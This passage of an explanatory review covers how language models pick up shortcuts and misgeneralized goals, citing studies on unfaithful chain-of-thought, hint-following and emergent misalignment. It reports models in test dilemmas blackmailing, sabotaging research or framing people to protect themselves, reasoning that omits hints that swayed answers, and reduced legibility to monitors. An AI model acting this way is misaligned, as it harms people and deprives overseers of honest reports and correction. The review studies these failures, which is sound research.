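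Each plausible sentence has an implausible partner with the same grammar, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." In a plausible sentence about a chase, a model can guess from general knowledge that the dog did the chasing, but it has to follow the grammar to know who seated the waiter. The sentences have one to six levels of nesting, and the questions ask who did what and what led to it.

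Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a reasoning counterpart. Without reasoning, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at the first two levels. From the third level on, they did better on plausible sentences, and the average gap grew to more than 9 points at the sixth. Reasoning improved accuracy, but in their written steps models still chose a plausible relationship over the one in the sentence, or refused to report an implausible one.

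Longer reasoning can even lead a model toward a spurious feature. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) had models predict students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Without demonstrations, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it answered immediately. When given more room to reason, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, but several models showed no clear trend and Qwen3-32B improved.

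Including eight or sixteen randomly chosen students with their real grades in the prompt largely corrected this. Claude Opus 4's predictions then stayed closely tied to study time however long it reasoned. The problem came from the model's own ideas about what affects grades, and the random examples countered those ideas because they contained evidence against the spurious feature. This is one of the clearer cases in which few-shot prompting reduced reliance on such a feature.

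Gema and colleagues also hid trivial questions among distractions. In one prompt, they wrote that the user had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning but only 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 got about 70 percent right in its shortest responses and 30 percent in its longest. The R1 comparison doesn't prove that length caused the errors, since a model may also write more when it is already going wrong. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

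These results qualify the encouraging result from the negation test. Step-by-step reasoning gives a model a chance to dismiss irrelevant material, but also more chances to use it. Gema and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions.

### Right answers after the wrong rule

Models sometimes write down the rule they are following, which lets a user spot a shortcut by reading the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers". The model wrote that the hypothesis restated the premise because the two were "syntactically identical", which nearly states the subsequence rule.

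But a model's answer doesn't necessarily depend on the rule it states. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models tasks in which a definite rule connected the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations, such as translating into an invented language. The models were right about 5 percentage points more often when they answered directly than when they reasoned first.

On MiniSCAN, one of the translation tasks, Zheng and colleagues separately tested whether models could state the correct rule and whether they could apply it once they had it. The models did both on only 5.32 percent of items, but with chain of thought they got 16.65 percent right, often after stating a wrong rule. The researchers conclude that the models also picked up the pattern in a way that never appeared in their reasoning.

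That unwritten process seems to work less well when a long text separates the demonstrations from the answer. Accuracy generally fell even when the text was unrelated to the task, such as a recited Shakespeare sonnet. It rose substantially when the researchers moved the model's reasoning before the demonstrations. Reasoning models had the same problem. DeepSeek R1 averaged 26.8 percent on three of the tasks, compared with 28.4 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly, and o1-mini and QwQ-32B did worse. The tasks involved unfamiliar rules, not spurious features, but the results show that a model can give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. If a model relied on a shortcut, it could also give a wrong answer with a correct explanation.

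Agreement between a model's answer and its written reasoning doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the reasoning steps can themselves be one, as Gemini Pro's were with the bankers. Still, Mueller and colleagues found that models whose answers matched their stated analysis of a sentence tended to generalize better (a rank correlation of 0.71).

Automated checks of explanations can also be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to look for contradictions within each explanation. GPT-4 answered every non-entailment item for lexical overlap correctly, but the check rated only 11.3 percent of its explanations as free of contradictions. A good explanation of why one sentence doesn't follow from another may well quote two conflicting statements, and the check could have counted that as a contradiction.

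### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A more direct test is to plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one of their experiments, the correct answer to every demonstration was option A. This pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention it, so someone reading only the explanations could not tell that the models had picked up a shortcut.

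In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Responses that left out the hint were longer on average, so detail was not a sign of honesty. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

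Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The hints, which all pointed to a wrong answer, included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that option before, and a supposedly stolen answer key. On average, the hints changed a model's answer to the suggested one in 20 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and these rates had little to do with model size.

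These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor's opinion, a judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging its influence in 53.9 percent of cases. A second method, which began by searching for words such as "professor", gave 97.3 percent. Reasoning can mention a hint without stating that the hint influenced the answer. DeepSeek R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

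Reasoning models usually write their steps separately from the final answer, so it also matters which text a user can see. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that 11.8 percent of the responses that followed a hint mentioned it in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

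Written reasoning that relies on a shortcut is therefore useful evidence that the model used it. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, that is much weaker evidence that the model avoided it, and how much weaker depends on the model and the kind of influence. Models may also acknowledge shortcuts like word overlap less often than they acknowledge hints, because a hint is a sentence in the prompt that the model can quote, while a model may respond to overlap without ever putting it into words. Young's experiment included one influence of this kind, which moved the suggested answer to position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints because it added no text for a model to acknowledge.

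Changing the suspected feature is still the safer test. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer is correct with a hint but wrong without it. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the tester needs many questions or repeated runs. The tester also has to know which feature to change, and reading the reasoning can suggest candidates.

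## What the evidence says about abilities and learned goals

A model generalizes for the intended reason if its answers depend on the intended feature and would still follow that feature where the known alternative rules give different answers. If a user wants the film and restaurant reviews classified by sentiment, the model should label a positive restaurant review 1, even though every restaurant review in the prompt was labeled 0. The definition concerns how answers change with the input, so a correct written explanation isn't enough to meet it, since models can leave real influences out of their reasoning.

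### From a good score to the intended reason

The inference from good test results to this conclusion needs five premises:

1. The model answers most test items correctly.
2. On enough of those items, the alternative rules give the wrong answer.
3. Nothing else explains the correct answers on those items, such as a preference for one label or training on very similar items.
4. The alternatives include every rule that the model might plausibly be following.
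5. The inputs the model will meet in use don't differ from the test items in ways that would change which rule it follows.

A tester can't tell which rule a model follows from items where the intended rule and the shortcut give the same answer, just as a Bayesian learner can't tell which rule is intended from demonstrations that fit both. If a model errs on 10 percent of items whichever rule it follows, three correct responses where the rules disagree multiply the odds that it follows the intended rule by 729, while ten thousand correct responses where they agree leave the odds unchanged.

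Ordinary test sets contain few items that show whether a model relies on a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 pairs that contradict the strict overlap rule among MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs. On a test set with the same proportions, a model that used the rule wherever it applied and was otherwise perfect would lose about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. A model that didn't use the rule but made random errors on 1 percent of the pairs would score lower.

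A model can do well on a challenge set for the wrong reason, as BERT may have done on HANS after training on pairs built from the same templates. A challenge set also rules out only the shortcuts its designers thought of. HANS targets word overlap, so a model could get every item right and still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Suppose a tester initially gives the intended rule a probability of 50 percent, a known shortcut 30 percent, and an unknown rule 20 percent, and the unknown rule agrees with the intended one on every challenge item. If the model passes, the known shortcut is ruled out and the probability of the intended rule rises to 50 / (50 + 20), or 71 percent. Ten times as many items of the same kind would leave it at 71 percent, because only a different kind of item could count against the unknown rule.

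Mueller and colleagues found such a rule. Most of their models' errors in forming questions came from an unexpected third rule about negated verbs, which the researchers could detect because their sentences also varied in negation.

A model that fails a challenge set may still be able to do the task. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. By this standard, text-davinci-002 was already capable of sorting reviews by topic, because it only needed label words that hinted at topic.

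### When the learned rule is a goal

The same problem arises when a model learns to act instead of to label. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training, then competently pursues it in new situations. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correctly specified, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

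Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible as a check. The agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still earned almost the same reward, evidently because it had been hitting coins by accident on its way there. When the coin's position varied during training, even if only within the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, but the researchers knew which feature to vary.

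In their general account, as with any underspecified examples, two settings of a model's weights can both score well in training but behave differently on new data. Inductive biases and chance then decide which one training produces. Shah and colleagues then speak of goal misgeneralization when three conditions hold in the new situation:

- The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behavior doesn't fit that goal.
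- Its behavior does fit some other goal.

A "goal" here is a description of the model's behavior, much as a shortcut is. Using the term doesn't assume that the model represents a goal internally or wants to achieve it.

Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent. In another of their examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that went to the wrong spheres, it followed that partner skillfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that improving an agent's ability to predict the results of its actions should reduce breakdowns but could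 worsen goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong goal.

### Needless questions from a few-shot prompt

Shah and colleagues also found a case in which a model learned from a prompt alone. They asked Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt contained ten short dialogues. In each, a user gave an expression with exactly two unknown values, and the computer asked for both and then stated the answer. The test expressions had between zero and three unknown values, and the researchers used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

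Gopher handled problems with one or three unknown values correctly, although it had seen only examples with two. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user replied that it was 6, it answered 8. The table compares this behavior with three rules that all fit the demonstrations. Its numbers show how many questions are asked before answering.

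| Unknown values | Ask about each unknown | The same, but ask at least once | Always ask twice | Gopher's typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | a needless question |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (as in the prompt) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A tester who tried only expressions with one, two or three unknown values would have concluded that Gopher had learned the intended rule. The tests with one and three unknowns rule out a habit of always asking twice, but none of the tests can rule out a habit of asking at least once, because it produces the same behavior as the intended rule on all of them.

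As in the prompt of film and restaurant reviews, more than one rule fits every demonstration here. But the labels "1" and "0" in the reviews prompt give no hint of which rule the user wants, whereas Gopher's prompt opened with a description of the task. The description covered expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and had the computer give the answer once all values were known. A careful human reader would have known not to ask a question when there were no unknown variables. The prompt as a whole was not underspecified, but Gopher followed its demonstrations anyway. Gopher was a base model, and instructions had little effect on the base version of GPT-3 either.

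The reviews also differ from Gopher's demonstrations because their topic varies along with the label, so there is a spurious correlation to find. Gopher's demonstrations all had two unknown values. Because that number never varied, a statistical search for features linked to the right answer would have found nothing suspicious. Nobody can list all such constant features in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that training data always have many of them, such as the absence of a pandemic.

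Whether Gopher's habit counts as a goal depends partly on the definition. In every dialogue, the line after the user's expression began with "What's", so a model that merely continued this pattern would also ask about the 6. The definition covers that case because it requires only that the behavior fit a goal. Varying the wording and layout of the dialogues would show whether the habit depends on the surface pattern. The habit is also much less persistent than the problem in CoinRun. It lasts only as long as the prompt, and the user can try to remove it by adding a dialogue with no unknown values, while the CoinRun agent needed new training.

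Shah and colleagues give InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, as a possible case of goal misgeneralization outside the laboratory. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to give informative answers to every question because most of its training questions were harmless. However, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded such advice. If so, the feedback was wrong and the model generalized from it correctly. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

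### Narrow examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Gopher's demonstrations affected only how it did arithmetic, but narrow examples can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in fine-tuned models that gave harmful answers to all kinds of questions after training on one kind of bad behavior. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt can cause it without changing the weights. They attributed it to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context.

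Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which part of the prompt is responsible for misaligned responses. They put eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports in a prompt, either as demonstrations or as documents to consult, and asked a Gemini 3.1 Pro model 64 questions, many of them unrelated to those topics. Another model scored each response. The rate of misalignment was higher with demonstrations than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced a response found similar rates.

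The next table covers only the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or crime. It gives the percentage of responses that were coherent but misaligned. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with fewer sets of answers.

| What the prompt contained | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless answers as demonstrations | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| The same answers as documents | 1.1 | 1.4 |
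| Reckless documents, with an instruction to continue their style | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Harmless documents, with the same instruction | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In one case, a user wrote about feeling isolated after moving abroad. When the prompt included reckless financial answers as demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing sources of support. It suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people when the same text appeared as documents instead.

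Eight demonstrations of reckless answers about money fit both a narrow rule, to be reckless about money, and a broad one, to be reckless about everything. The Gemini model often followed the broad rule. Using few examples did not prevent this. The effect in finance was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. But the broad rule may be a reasonable reading of a prompt that presents reckless answers as the model's own and leaves the next answer open. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following could explain their results.

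The effect also depends heavily on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, at 10.9 points for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it, nor did a set of open models, even with 128 demonstrations. In the Gemini model, a system message (a separate instruction from the developer) marking the text as untrusted evidence cut misaligned responses to zero in 105 tests, even when the text told the model to imitate it.

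Narrow fine-tuning data can do similar damage even when none of the examples is harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples of behavior that was right in its original context, then tested them in a context where the same behavior was wrong. On gender equality, the share of misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent.

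These experiments used different models, data and questions, so they can't show whether narrow data do more harm in a prompt or in fine-tuning. In practice, the effect of fine-tuning lasts longer because it reaches everyone who uses the model afterwards, while a bad prompt affects only the responses that follow it.

### Naming the spurious correlation during training

A prompt can also change what a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior to each training example, then left it out when they used the model. During training, the model can produce the answers by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to adopt the behavior by default.

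One of their experiments used restaurant reviews with the same kind of link between ambiance and praise as in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Reviews mentioning ambiance had sentiment scores of 3 or 4 out of 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with tags naming the subjects it mentioned, which made the correlation easy to find. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these reviews and tested it on others in which the link was reversed. Without an added instruction, the model relied on ambiance, which lowered its accuracy.

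The researchers then tried six instructions that described the correlation, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, averaged over at least ten training runs. Even the worst did substantially better than an existing method that adds a cautionary instruction only at test time. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, was much less effective, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also worked when food was the spurious feature and the reviews had no tags.

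To predict which instructions would work, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each one made the model rely on ambiance before any fine-tuning. The correlation between this and accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.90. They offer a simple formula for it:

change in the habit = k · (T* − Tₛ)

T* is how strongly the training answers display the habit, and Tₛ is how strongly the untrained model displays it when given the instruction. The change is measured without the instruction, and k is the share of the training effect that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose the training answers display a habit at 80 out of 100 and the instruction alone brings the untrained model to 70. If k = 1, training with the instruction raises the habit by 10 points. Training without the instruction would raise it by 70 points in a model that started at 10. In a small test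 with other traits, k was usually close to 1.

This method can help when developers must use data that contain a spurious correlation, but they have to know about the correlation to describe it. A drawback is that, when told to rely on ambiance, the model trained this way did so more than one trained without the instruction. Small changes in wording can also greatly alter the method's effect. In an experiment on models agreeing with users' wrong answers, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

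### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a developer finds bad behavior in a test and trains the model on similar cases. The tests put Claude, Anthropic's model, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of cases.

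Initial fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, about 30 million tokens of text, reduced the model's misbehavior only to 15 percent. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and with 85 million tokens of such text it fell to about 1 percent. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

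A quite different dataset, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, had broader effects. The AI isn't the one tempted to misbehave in these conversations. Training on just 3 million tokens of them matched the result of the 85 million tokens on the original test, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate on the test was 19 percent.

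Training on scenarios close to the test undermined the third premise of the inference from good results, which is that nothing else explains the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data. A reader who saw only the blackmail rate would have had good reason to trust the model more than its behavior elsewhere justified.

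Training against a test doesn't always have such narrow effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving general ability, which may have made narrow fixes less likely to succeed. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten problems.

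Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's assessment at the end of that year, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

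### Features more salient than truth

All these tests depend on someone knowing the right answer. For questions too hard for people to check, researchers have tried to get truthful answers from a model without correct labels for those questions. Some methods use no labels at all, while others train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Such a method may pick up a feature other than truth if that feature stands out more to the model.

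Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one method, a form of in-context learning, the model repeatedly labels examples and uses them as demonstrations for labeling more. Other methods trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

In one experiment, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a school math problem was correct. When the researchers added a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracy of most methods changed by less than 5 points when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, and by less than 2 points when they changed its tense.

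They also used comments from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. Every method's predictions mostly followed political leaning when the question was about political leaning, and almost every method's predictions still did when the question was about factual correctness. The question's wording was the model's only indication of the intended feature, and it had too little effect.

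The math result is the stronger evidence, because the same model solved the same problems with and without the character. A small model answering without reasoning may lack the information to judge whether a politician's statement is true, which would leave only the political feature to base its answer on. Salience does not yet explain much, because Canavan and colleagues infer which features are salient from how the methods behave. An independent measure, like the extractability that Lovering and colleagues calculated, would let researchers predict the failures.

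Nobody could write a test like HANS for questions that people can't answer, so a method that tracked what some person believes could go unnoticed. Combining several probes or adding training on easy questions helped in some of the experiments, but not reliably.

### Do pretrained preferences favor the intended goal?

One reason for hope is that pretraining on human text may bias a model strongly toward the rules people usually intend. When examples fit several rules, which one the model follows depends on the biases it already has. GPT-3 followed sentiment rather than punctuation without any help. Perhaps larger models will likewise favor honesty over saying whatever earns approval, even if both fit their training data.

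The best evidence that earlier preferences can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America.

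The copies then generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the earlier documents must have caused the difference. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and the ambiguous cheese conversations together, so the conversations also contributed.

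Li and colleagues then applied the method to dilemmas like those in Anthropic's tests. They trained models on documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, then on short conversations showing good behavior. Misbehavior fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively. With much more conversation data, however, this second approach matched the first on Qwen3-32B.

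These experiments show that earlier training can favor the intended goal, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining does. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that pretraining works against it in their dilemmas. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on pretraining and continues the scene like a story about a dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

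Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report evidence that fits both views. They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. So what the model had learned earlier seems to matter, but the result doesn't show that it usually helps.

To support the hopeful reply, researchers would have to measure a model's preference between the intended goal and specific alternatives before it sees any task data, then show that this preference predicts what the model does after training on data that fit all of those goals. The preference would also have to stay the same despite changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new name for the AI or a slightly later checkpoint. OLMo 3's choice between arithmetic and counting failed the checkpoint test, reversing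 twice within 40 billion tokens of pretraining. Finally, researchers would have to test the model on cases where the goals call for different actions, and keep similar cases out of the training data. Otherwise, a good result would be as hard to interpret as Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate.
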